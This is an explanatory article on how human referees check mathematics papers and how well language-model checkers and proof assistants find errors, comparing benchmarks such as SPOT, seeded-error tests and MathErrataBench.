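# Can automated referees replace human reviewers in mathematics? What machine checking catches and what it misses

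## What a mathematics referee does and which machines can help

Mathematicians usually call peer review refereeing. Before a journal decides whether to publish a paper, an outside expert, called the referee, reads it and sends the editor a report with a recommendation and a list of corrections. The author normally never learns who the referee was. Computer programs have begun to do parts of this job. An automated referee is a program that reads a paper and writes a report on its faults and merits. It is usually built on a language model, which is software that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to requests. An older kind of software, the proof assistant, checks proofs that someone has rewritten in a formal language. Whether such programs could replace human referees depends on what referees do now, which is less than most people outside mathematics suppose.

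Guides to mathematical publishing usually trace the referee's duties to the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood, who asked whether a paper is new, correct and surprising. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, added a fourth question, whether the paper is well written, and asked journal editors to rate each task from 1 to 5. Of the 27 editors they wrote to in March 2009, 13 replied. Novelty averaged 4.7, correctness 4.5, interest 4.3 and good writing 3.5. With so few replies, the order of the first three means little, but good writing probably does rank below them. One editor explained that a paper has to be new, correct and interesting to be accepted, and that refereeing then tries to improve the writing.

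"Interesting" and "surprising" are loose words for what mathematicians also call significance, which is how much a result matters to other mathematics, as distinct from whether it is correct. The most prestigious journals judge significance first. Greiffenhagen (2023), a sociologist who has studied how mathematics journals work, reports that they ask senior experts for "quick opinions" on a paper's importance and send it for a full check only if the opinions are good. The full check often goes to a younger mathematician with more time. Journals adopted this order because submissions were rising and checking takes a lot of work, so a correct paper that seems unimportant may never be checked. If a machine could check proofs with little effort, journals would have much less reason to judge significance first.

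### How referees check a proof

Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 editors and 8 people who worked for publishers for a companion study, *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, and collected 120 quick opinions and 100 technical reports. Editors usually ask for only one full report, because the work is too heavy to duplicate. Interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average. Some had spent far longer, and one recalled doing nothing else for about six weeks.

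Few referees read a paper line by line. They first look for the overall structure of the argument and then go to the steps that have to be difficult. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because they had thought about the problem before and knew the decisive step had to come around there. The passages in between get much less attention if they look plausible. Another interviewee admitted to reading the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believing the second.

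Referees also let suspicion guide their reading, since an expert can know that something is wrong before finding out what. A lemma (an auxiliary result used to prove the main theorem) may seem to conflict with what the referee knows of the field, or the methods may look too weak to prove the theorem. Sometimes the level of detail drops suddenly, and a referee who notices will want every word of that passage checked.

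This style of reading catches some errors more reliably than others. A local error is visible in one step or a few lines, such as a wrong sign, a false inequality, or a missing case. A structural error shows only when someone compares distant parts of a paper, as when the author uses a lemma where its hypotheses fail. A referee who concentrates on the crux will probably catch a local error there but may well miss the same slip in a routine lemma. Finding a structural error depends on luck and memory, because the referee must have read both passages and remember the first when reading the second.

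Apart from typing errors, referees mostly report gaps, places where the reader cannot get from one line to the next. Authors leave out steps on purpose, because a proof with everything written down would be too long to follow. A gap may be harmless or may hide a mistake that ruins the paper, and the referee often cannot tell which, as one referee writes in a report in Greiffenhagen's collection. The best-known case is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nick Katz, one of the referees, emailed Wiles many questions. Wiles answered nearly all of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the same material. Wiles later repaired the proof with Richard Taylor. Some cases are never resolved, because the author insists that the proof is complete and the referee, unable to point to a mistake, stays unconvinced.

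Referees also save effort by considering who wrote the paper. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said openly that an established author gets a lighter check than a recent PhD, at least within the author's usual field. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports a small experiment that supports this. Nine mathematicians read six arguments attributed to either a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate, and they judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. Editors defend the habit as a sensible use of scarce time, and they hold the author responsible for correctness in any case. One editor put the author's share of the responsibility at 100% and the referee's at 85%.

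### How reliable the checking is

Editors disagree on how much checking they want. In the survey by Geist and colleagues, six of the eleven who answered this question thought a referee should check all proofs in detail, and five thought some were enough. One of the six added that in practice even a referee who checks only some proofs is welcome. Estimates of the time needed to check correctness ranged from 5 to 80 hours. On average, the editors thought 52.3% of referees do this part of the job well, with 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at middling ones. These figures are impressions from a small number of editors, though editors do read the referees' reports.

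The same authors also tried to measure whether referees agree with one another. That is impossible where each paper has one referee, so they turned to conferences: one in mathematics and seven in theoretical computer science, whose results are also theorems. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement *p*ₒ for the agreement *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

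A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for the mathematics conference, between 0.20 and 0.56 for the computer science ones, and 0.13 on average for four sets of reviews from neuroscience and information science. So theorem-based fields seem to have more consistent referees. But these figures measure agreement on the verdict (accept, revise or reject), and two referees who both skimmed a paper can still agree on a verdict.

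Mathematicians don't always agree on whether an argument is a valid proof. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) gave 109 research mathematicians a purported proof from undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When shown a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting the proof, most of those who had accepted it kept their view. If they had merely overlooked the problem, we would expect them to change their minds, so the disagreement seems to be about standards for how much a proof may leave unsaid.

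A later study is more reassuring. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted argument as a proof and 39% accepted a visual one, while agreement on the three ordinary arguments was above 98%. Both results are probably right. Mathematicians agree on clear cases but disagree about unusual methods and about which gaps are permissible. Referees spend much of their time on gaps.

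The computer scientist Leslie Lamport found almost no data on how many errors get past referees, so he compiled some from reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley who read papers with unusual care. Bergman wrote the reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that summarises papers after publication. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) counted 84 reviews, of which 28 reported a serious error, meaning a false statement that the author believed and could not easily correct. In 11 of the 28, a stated result was itself wrong. Two of those false theorems relied on other papers in which Bergman had also found mistakes. The sample is small and not random, it comes from one reviewer in one area of algebra, and Lamport alone decided which errors were serious, but a third is still a high share for papers that journals had already accepted.

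Mathematicians accept this because refereeing is only the first filter. Most of the people Greiffenhagen interviewed believed that the community eventually finds the mistakes in important papers, typically when someone tries to use the results. Mistakes in a paper that nobody studies may never be found. One interviewee had colleagues who concluded that refereeing is hardly needed, since it does not matter whether an unread paper is correct, but most interviewees still thought refereeing was important. One said that the referee adds "a bit of certainty", and another valued refereeing because it means at least one person reads the paper.

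### The refereeing of the Kepler conjecture

Sometimes a dozen experts can work for years on a proof and still be only partly certain that it is correct. About four centuries ago, the astronomer Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the stacked pyramid used at fruit stalls, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. It combined hundreds of pages of argument with computer calculations covering a huge number of cases. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, assigned twelve referees to it, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth of the Rényi Institute in Budapest.

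The referees could not fully check the computer part of the proof. *Does the proof stack up?*, a 2003 feature in *Nature*, explained that rerunning the programs would not have been enough, because the referees needed to know whether the programs did what the proof required. The code with its inputs and outputs took up three gigabytes, far more than anyone could inspect. The referees made consistency checks and retraced the thinking behind each step. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. According to *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, from Cambridge University Press, the referees had found no errors in the many parts they checked but lacked the time and energy for the rest. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that they "became exhausted and quit". The proof was published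 in full nearly eight years after submission, together with a new policy under which the *Annals* might not check the computer part of such a proof line by line.

The panel's 99% was a statement of confidence, not a calculated figure. Most of the remaining doubt concerned the material that no one had been able to read. After publication, Hales, Harrison and colleagues reorganised the argument to make it more transparent and listed errata in the original, in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The theorem stood, and Hales went on to lead a project that verified the whole proof with proof assistants. The panel had included some of the best-qualified people in the world, but they could not sustain the attention needed to check everything, as a machine can.

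### Two kinds of machine

A language model used as a referee works on the paper as the author wrote it. A user uploads the file and asks for errors, and the model returns a list of objections in ordinary prose, usually within minutes. It can comment on anything a human referee would, including novelty, significance and style. It does not tire on page 60, and it can check the dull lemmas that people skip. But its report is not guaranteed to be correct. It can miss a false step, and it can object to a sound step as confidently as to a false one. David Craven, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, says commercial models became useful for mathematics around June 2026. *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) sketches the benign use, in which an author has the model look for earlier results and test lemmas, and it finds a counterexample to a step that the author would otherwise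 have spent weeks trying to prove.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and definitions. It cannot check a journal article directly. A person or program must first formalise the article, which means rewriting its definitions, theorems and proofs in the proof assistant's language and replacing every "it is easy to see that" with an actual argument. The check is then far stricter than anything a human referee attempts, and the author's reputation does not affect it. But it covers only correctness, so a proof assistant will accept a trivial or century-old theorem as readily as a breakthrough. It also checks the theorem as formalised, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. The Kepler referees had a similar difficulty with Hales's programs.

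Both kinds of machine could help check correctness. Only the language model can help assess novelty, significance and readability, and its report on those is an opinion.

### Measuring a checker

Three numbers are used to measure how well a checker finds errors. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real errors that it finds. Precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. The false alarm rate is the share of sound papers or passages in which it reports an error.

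Suppose a journal has 90 papers, of which 30 contain one serious error each, roughly the proportion that Lamport found. A program makes at most one report per paper. It finds the error in 24 of the 30 faulty papers, a detection rate of 80%, and reports a nonexistent error in 12 of the 60 sound papers, a false alarm rate of 20%. Of its 36 reports, 24 are correct, so its precision is 67%.

If a journal with more careful authors uses the same program, and only 5 of its 90 papers are faulty, the program will find 4 of the 5 errors at the same rates and raise 17 false alarms among the 85 sound papers. Precision drops to 4/21, or 19%, and an editor who follows up its reports will waste about four checks in five. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common errors were in the papers tested. A high detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since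 a program that objected to every line would miss nothing.

Computing any of these numbers requires knowing where the real errors are. Researchers can use papers whose mistakes are already public, or insert errors on purpose, called seeded errors, to see whether the checker finds them. Gaps are hard to score with either method. If a program reports a missing justification that the author could supply in an afternoon, the report could count as a hit or a false alarm, and the mathematicians whom Inglis and colleagues tested would not all have agreed on which.

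There is also no human figure to compare with the machine's. The editors' 52.3% is an estimate of how many referees do a good job, not of the share of errors they catch. Lamport's one-third figure is closer, but it covers only errors that got past the referees. Calculating a detection rate from it would also require the number of errors referees stopped, which journals do not publish.

### Why the question is pressing now

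Mathematicians post most of their new papers on arXiv, a public server for manuscripts that have not yet been peer reviewed. By Craven's count, it received 4,040 mathematics papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56%. Craven expects more than twice as many papers in January 2027 as in January 2026. These totals don't measure how many papers a model wrote or helped to write, and some of the rise may have other causes. But Craven's experience makes AI models a plausible main cause. Craven can now get a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem by pressing a button, and could feasibly produce two a day while reading each with care. AI companies also release their own mathematics, including 722 manuscripts from OpenAI in October 2026.

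If each of the 2,267 additional papers in August went to a journal and took one referee the usual eight to ten hours, they would add between 18,000 and 23,000 hours of work. The supply of referees does not grow to match. Craven points out that editors will not want to send papers to people known for mass-producing them with AI, so the requests fall on the same experts as before. Refereeing is unpaid, and mathematicians do it because they want their own papers reviewed, but using a language model to write papers adds to the work without adding a referee.

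arXiv has responded by limiting how many papers one person may submit. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, a *Times Higher Education* article of 3 November, reports that the cap has sharpened the debate over how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality AI output. A cap restrains the most prolific submitters. It does much less about the growth that Craven describes, in which a great many people each write a few more papers than they used to, and it adds no referees. Journals and conferences, meanwhile, have started to write rules on whether a referee may pass some of the reading to a machine.

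## Searching a written proof for errors with a language model

The simplest way to referee a paper automatically is to give a language model the whole paper and ask for a list of mistakes. Recent models find many real errors this way, but a single request leaves much of a long paper barely examined. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and careful work on one hard lemma can run to many pages. That working has to fit alongside the paper in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The better checkers therefore divide the work into stages.

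### How a checker works

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes one such checker in detail. The Paper Assistant Tool, or PAT, runs on Google's Gemini models and specialises in mathematics and computer science. It looks for objective errors and suggests improvements but does not rate papers.

PAT first uses a language model called the segmenter to group the paper's pages into segments by theme. Segments can overlap, and the pages in a segment need not be consecutive, so a theorem on page 6 can be in the same segment as its proof in an appendix. The segmenter also gives each segment a budget of computing time, with more for dense and difficult passages.

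Other checkers split the proof into individual claims. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof in ordinary language as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument leading from one to the other. The model can compare the rewritten proof with the original and repair any differences. It then checks each module separately to see whether the argument establishes the conclusion. If the argument uses an earlier result, the model also checks whether the proof has shown that the premises of that result hold.

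Next, the checker examines each part many times, because a model may miss an error on one pass and find it on another. If one pass finds a given error with probability *p*, and the passes are independent, then the chance that at least one of *k* passes finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each pass has a 10% chance of finding an error, ten independent passes have a 65% chance of finding it. But false objections also accumulate. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten objections per pass, so that someone must read about a hundred objections to find one real error. Independent passes may also repeatedly check the same pages. PAT coordinates the passes so that each reviewing agent (a model with its own instructions and task) concentrates on one segment and can refer to the rest of the paper.

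The most useful thing a checker can do with a suspicious claim is try to refute it. A counterexample is an object that satisfies the hypotheses but violates the conclusion, and a person can usually confirm one in minutes. A demonstration in *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) uses a short note that claims *x*² ≥ *x* for every real number *x*, on the grounds that *x* and *x* − 1 always have the same sign. The value *x* = 1/2 refutes it, since 1/4 is less than 1/2. In a withdrawn paper about dual Banach spaces (a kind of infinite-dimensional space), Gemini accepted a false claim about certain linear maps when given a single request. PAT constructed a counterexample to the claim, which also invalidated the main theorem.

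Ordinary software can do part of this work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called SKEPTHICAL, which runs four modules in parallel. Its mathematics module sends the key equations to a computer algebra program, which tests whether the two sides are equal and whether the physical units match. The numerics module writes Python code to check whether the paper's numbers agree with one another, and the citations module retrieves the cited papers and compares them with the paper's claims about them. For everything else, language models from different companies write separate reports, which another model merges. A model can also write code to test a conjecture on small cases, which *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing before anyone attempts a general proof. These tests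 are much better at refuting claims than at confirming them, because a false statement about all graphs may still hold for every graph with up to eight vertices.

The checker then has to discard its weak objections. Woodruff and colleagues found that a plain request for a review often gives superficial results. They tell the model to write a review, search it for invented or mistaken objections, and revise it, several times over. In PAT, a synthesis agent merges duplicate objections and uses Google search to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist. Barkallah and colleagues give a separate model all the objections and a description of how strict to be, so an author preparing a final draft can ask for typos and an editor can leave them out.

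Even the last step, writing the report, can introduce mistakes. When She and Wang ran their checker on the short note, which has only two lemmas, a separate agent compared the draft report with the records of the check and found nine problems, including a suggested repair that no earlier stage had produced. When Google offered PAT to people submitting papers to two conferences, STOC and ICML, computer scientists found that it still reports errors in sound proofs.

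### The same mistake in one line and across forty pages

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Since *f* is continuous on the bounded open interval (*a*, *b*), it is bounded." A function is bounded if its values all lie between two fixed numbers. An open interval leaves out its endpoints. The checker first writes out the claim:

- Premise: *f* is a continuous function on (*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are real numbers.
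- Conclusion: there is a number *M* such that |*f*(*x*)| ≤ *M* for every *x* in (*a*, *b*).

It then looks for a continuous function that grows without limit, naturally starting near a missing endpoint. The function 1/*x* works on (0, 1). It is continuous there because *x* is never 0. For any positive *M*, the point *x* = 1/(*M* + 1) lies in the interval, and the function's value there is *M* + 1, which is larger than *M*, so the claim is false. The author probably had in mind a theorem that requires a closed interval, which includes its endpoints. This is a local error, since the checker needed only the sentence itself to find it.

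Now suppose the author remembers the theorem correctly. Lemma 2, on page 5, states that a continuous function on a closed bounded interval is bounded, which is true. On page 12 the author redefines *I* as the interval (0, 1) for the rest of the paper. On page 38 the author writes, "The function *g* is continuous on *I*, so by Lemma 2 it is bounded." The mathematical mistake is the same as before, but this time it is a structural error, meaning that each of the three passages looks fine when read alone.

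Structural errors are harder to find partly because there are so many combinations of statements to check. A paper with 200 statements has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples, and the mistake about *g* involves three statements. No checker can examine every combination carefully. Giving the model the whole paper at once doesn't solve this, because models tend to perform worse as their input gets longer.

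A counterexample is also a less direct test here, because Lemma 2 is true and the error lies in applying it to *I*. Whether the error matters depends on *g*, which may be defined on yet another page. If *g*(*x*) = 1/*x*, the conclusion is false and the theorem may collapse, but if *g*(*x*) = *x*², the conclusion is true and the author only needs a better reason for it. In either case, everything after page 38 can follow correctly from the claim that *g* is bounded. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) makes the same point about proofs in general, that one wrong assertion can make the whole argument fail even if every other step is valid.

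The modules of Barkallah and colleagues are meant to turn structural errors into local ones. The words "by Lemma 2" direct the checker to that lemma, so it can compare the lemma's premises with the sentence on page 38 and check whether *I* is closed. In one of their examples, a proof of an Olympiad problem first shows that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma wrongly takes this to mean that all nonzero elements of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The checker caught the error once the two statements were placed side by side.

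This depends on the rewriting being accurate. If an author uses a lemma without citing it, the checker may have no reference to follow back to page 5. A model may also paraphrase Lemma 2 loosely and drop the word "closed", which hides the error on page 38. Splitting can also cause false alarms. If the author states on page 3 that every function in the paper extends continuously to the endpoints of its interval, then 1/*x* is not a valid counterexample to anything on page 38, but a checker working without page 3 will offer it anyway.

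Checkers have found errors of this kind in research papers. Woodruff and colleagues describe a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough in building very short proofs that a computer can verify quickly. Its definition required perfect consistency, which must always hold, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, which allows a tiny probability of failure. The first human readers missed the mismatch, and Gemini found it under the protocol of repeated self-criticism. She and Wang report a similar case in a paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method of drawing random samples. The paper presents a corollary as "a direct consequence" of a theorem that limits how fast a certain gradient may grow. The checker found that this limit fails for some of the distributions the corollary covers, those with a parameter β between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58). A correction that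 the paper's authors posted seven years later, which the checker had no access to, gives the same range.

### Tests on errors that authors have admitted

Successful cases don't show how many errors a checker misses, so researchers also run checkers on papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers from ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that their authors confirmed, either by withdrawing the paper or by acknowledging a reader's criticism. Of these errors, 37 were in equations or proofs, and many of the others were duplicated images or figures that disagreed with the text.

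Son and colleagues gave each paper to ten models, eight times each, and asked for every error and its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a detection rate of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, which means it found about 19 of the 91 errors in a typical run, among more than 300 objections. It did much better on mathematics. In four tries, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. Across all types of error, it found 18.4% in one try and 37.8% in four. Four independent tries would have found 56%, but repetition helped less because some errors are easy for a model and it misses others almost every time.

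The precision of 6.1% is probably an underestimate, because Son and colleagues counted every objection that did not match a confirmed error as false. They thought it very unlikely that models were finding real errors outside the list, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Experts directly judged the objections that a different checker raised to published machine learning papers, and confirmed 263 of 316, a precision of 83.2%. Better models and different papers must account for some of the gap, but published papers clearly contain many errors that nobody has listed.

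Google tested PAT only on the part of SPOT closest to mathematics, 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). Jayaram and colleagues call this a 34% improvement, by which they mean 34 percentage points. The relative gain is about 62%.

The test has only 29 errors, so each one moves PAT's detection rate by more than three points, and a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 74% to 96%. The rate is also not comparable with o3's 21.1%, which includes image errors and comes from a stricter marking scheme. Jayaram and colleagues accepted any objection that was logically equivalent to the known error, and one of them checked every mark by hand. Their scheme seems fairer, but they give no precision for this test, so we can't tell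 how many false objections came with the 26 correct ones. Testing on retracted papers is also risky because the retraction notices are public and a model may have read them during training.

### Errors seeded on purpose

Zubeldia and colleagues avoided some of these problems by planting errors themselves. In November 2026 they published a test on 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, none longer than 20 pages. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three faulty ones. Each faulty copy contained four errors, one of each type: mathematics, numerics, citations and general issues. Each type was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. Mathematical errors could range from a wrong sign on a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense, and citation errors from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion. One astrophysics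 paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, which left 357 errors.

Eleven systems reviewed all the copies, and a twelfth reviewed only the astrophysics ones. Three models from different companies voted on whether each review had found each error. The table gives detection rates for six of the systems, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report. The long prompt contained the operating instructions that Zubeldia and colleagues wrote for SKEPTHICAL. Claude Code is a general-purpose agent that can run programs and fetch papers.

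| System | Mathematics (%) | Numerics (%) | Citations (%) | General (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 73.8 / 77.8 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 46.7 / 53.3 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 75.6 / 91.1 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 18.2 / 57.8 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 71.4 / 71.1 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 26.7 / 60.0 | 55.6 / 75.6 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 55.0 / 77.8 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 20.9 / 57.8 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
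| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 73.8 / 77.8 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 22.2 / 28.9 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 2.4 / 11.1 | 13.3 / 4.4 | 4.4 / 0.0 | 26.7 / 28.9 | 11.9 / 11.1 |

The choice of model made the biggest difference. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Google's test, however, a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro had found more than half of the mathematical errors. The two tests used different papers, prompts and marking, so a detection rate for "a language model" is hard to interpret without those details.

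Instructions mattered nearly as much for some systems. With the same model and tools, the long prompt raised Claude Code's overall detection rate by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. In the astrophysics runs, Claude Code wrote 21 substantial Python scripts under the long prompt and none under the short one. It never used the computer algebra program, even though the long prompt encouraged it to.

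SKEPTHICAL's clearest advantage was in astrophysics citations, where it found 46.7% of the errors and no other system found more than 26.7%. SKEPTHICAL has to retrieve and read the cited papers, while Claude Code could have fetched them but never did. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models could detect a method credited to the wrong paper from their existing knowledge of that literature. In mathematics, SKEPTHICAL had algebra software but detected no larger share of the errors than GPT-5.5 did by reading alone.

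As expected, nearly every system found blatant errors more easily than subtle ones. The three strongest systems still found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Two small open models trained specifically on reviews found less than 3% of all errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues used the clean copies to measure false objections. They report the share of a system's objections to clean papers that are clearly false, which was below 10% for most systems. This differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean papers that receive at least one false objection. If a checker makes ten objections to every clean paper and one of the ten is clearly false, its share of false objections is 10%, but its false alarm rate is 100%. SKEPTHICAL made 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and 2.8% of them were clearly false.

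Mathematical objections were much less reliable than the rest. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of all false objections in both fields. This is a bad sign for refereeing in mathematics, where most objections are mathematical. But the 67% may be too high. Zubeldia and colleagues judged the mathematical objections with SKEPTHICAL's mathematics module, which is designed mainly to check equations and units. It may not assess complaints about a missing hypothesis well, and it was part of one of the systems being tested.

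### How seeded errors differ from real ones

An experimenter who seeds errors in a paper knows where each one is, can vary its severity while holding the rest of the paper fixed, and has a clean copy for comparison. Seeded errors are therefore good for comparing checkers or testing whether a new prompt or tool helps, but they are a poor guide to how many of an author's own errors a checker would find.

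Errors planted in a proof to test a checker tend to be easier to find than real ones, partly because a real error usually spreads. An author who gets a sign wrong on line 12 carries it into line 13 and perhaps into the theorem. If an experimenter changes the sign only on line 12, line 13 still has the correct one, and the checker can detect the mismatch without understanding the mathematics. Real errors have also survived the author's own rereading, so the obvious ones are mostly gone. Structural errors are hard to plant, because the experimenter would need to find a lemma whose hypotheses matter many pages later and break the connection without leaving a visible inconsistency.

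The little direct evidence points the same way. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several review systems on seeded errors and on papers withdrawn from arXiv, and suggests that the seeded errors were generally easier to detect. It adds that the systems may also have done worse on the withdrawn papers because they were designed for machine learning, while most of those papers came from theoretical mathematics and physics.

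When a test uses real errors, it can be hard to judge whether a review has found them. In one case from *Beyond Imitation*, the author had withdrawn a paper "due to a flaw in Lemma 9" and gave no further detail. The automated review described Lemmas 7 and 9, on which the proof relied, as unconvincing, especially the algorithm in Lemma 9. The model that marked the review did not count this as a match. A collection of admitted errors also contains only errors that somebody noticed, so neither kind of test includes errors that every reader has missed so far.

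### Newer tests on research proofs

Several tests from 2026 use real errors in research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors had later posted a correction naming a faulty lemma, theorem or proposition. The papers contained 109 known errors. They ran GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, eight times on each paper. It missed about 40% of the errors both when it read the paper directly and when it worked through modules, though it did somewhat better with modules. On proofs of competition problems, the same model found about 90% of the faulty steps. The research test was lenient, since a checker got credit for naming the right lemma even if its reason was wrong.

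Barkallah and colleagues then built a smaller test with stricter marking, using proofs from a project called First Proof. In that project, mathematicians supplied problems from their own research, AI systems attempted them, and two or three mathematicians refereed each attempt. The test used 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, containing 24 errors in total, and a checker had to explain an error correctly to get credit for it. A single pass of their method with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, found 66% of the errors at a precision of 77%. GPT-5.5 reading the proofs directly found 54% at almost the same precision. Further passes raised the method's figure to 71% but barely changed the figure for direct reading. The comparison is useful because both approaches used the same model, but 24 errors is a small sample, and the proofs were written by machines. If a checker found a real error that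 the referees had missed, it was also counted as a false objection.

The largest of the new tests is MathErrataBench, which appeared in November 2026 in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models. Its 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis (the study of methods for computing approximate solutions), contain 717 known issues. The testers found most of these issues through corrections in later versions of the same papers. Only 47 are serious, meaning that fixing them would require an essentially new proof or greatly weaken the result, or that no fix is known.

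OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the seeded test, found 77.4% of all the issues and 45 of the 47 serious ones. No other model found more than 54.1% of the issues. On average, the eleven models found 53% of broken proof steps and 44% of missing or violated premises. The lower rate for premises is consistent with structural errors being harder to find, though some missing premises are visible in a single line. The models found only 35% of cases where the surrounding prose claims more than the mathematics proves.

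Finding every fault in a paper is much harder than finding most faults across many papers. GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in 92 of the 200 papers, but it correctly described every issue and judged its severity in only 24 of those. An editor checking for a fatal flaw would care more about the impressive 45 out of 47 result, but an author who wants a clean final version would still need another reader.

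*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests how well models write and check proofs in advanced mathematics, found that the models better at writing proofs were not always better at checking them, and that leading models still missed critical errors when checking. A journal would therefore have to test how well a model checks proofs before relying on it.

MathErrataBench does not measure precision, because its scoring ignores objections that match no known issue. This favours models that object a lot. GPT-6 Astra made about 15 objections per paper, while the others made between 2 and 7. Over 200 papers, it made roughly 3,000 objections and found 555 known issues. Nobody has judged the remaining objections, which number well over 2,000. Some are probably real errors that the authors never noticed, and others are false alarms that would each take a referee an afternoon to check.

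## Running an error checker on real papers

An editor who runs a checker on a new submission has no list of known errors to compare with its report. Somebody must work out whether each reported error is real, and nobody can count the errors that the checker missed. Researchers have now run checkers on tens of thousands of ordinary papers, and two computer science conferences have offered one to their authors. We know fairly well from the results how often checkers report errors, but we are much less sure how often those reports are correct.

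### A search for false theorems

In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics, published a study of 793 arXiv papers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, one of the study's five authors, summarises it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts.

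The study sorted the counterexamples by severity. In an edge case, the literal statement has a gap but the author's intention is clear, as when a theorem about all positive integers fails for *n* = 1 and the author was obviously thinking of larger numbers. A minor error has a simple repair, such as an extra hypothesis. A major error requires reworking a central claim. The numbers of papers below correspond to percentages Gehrunger gives for two periods. Each paper counts once, presumably under its worst counterexample.

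| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |
| Edge case | 183 (27.90%) | 30 (21.90%) |
| Minor error | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Major error | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |
| All papers | 656 | 137 |

In the older group, the model reported a counterexample to a main theorem in 422 of 656 papers, or 64%. The 39 papers with major errors should worry an editor. The others are less serious, because a competent reader corrects most edge cases while reading, and an author can fix a minor error in a line or two.

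How far to trust the 39 depends on who checked them. Gehrunger writes that each counterexample "was then verified and classified by severity", but doesn't say whether a person or a model did this, and describes the results as what "the model reported". If a model did all the checking, the table shows one program's output confirmed only by another program. That is less of a problem for counterexamples than for most objections, because a counterexample is a definite object that can be tested. But whoever tests it must also know what the author meant by each term, since whether it works can depend on a convention that the author adopted and the model overlooked. Distinguishing an edge case from a minor error also requires judging what the author intended.

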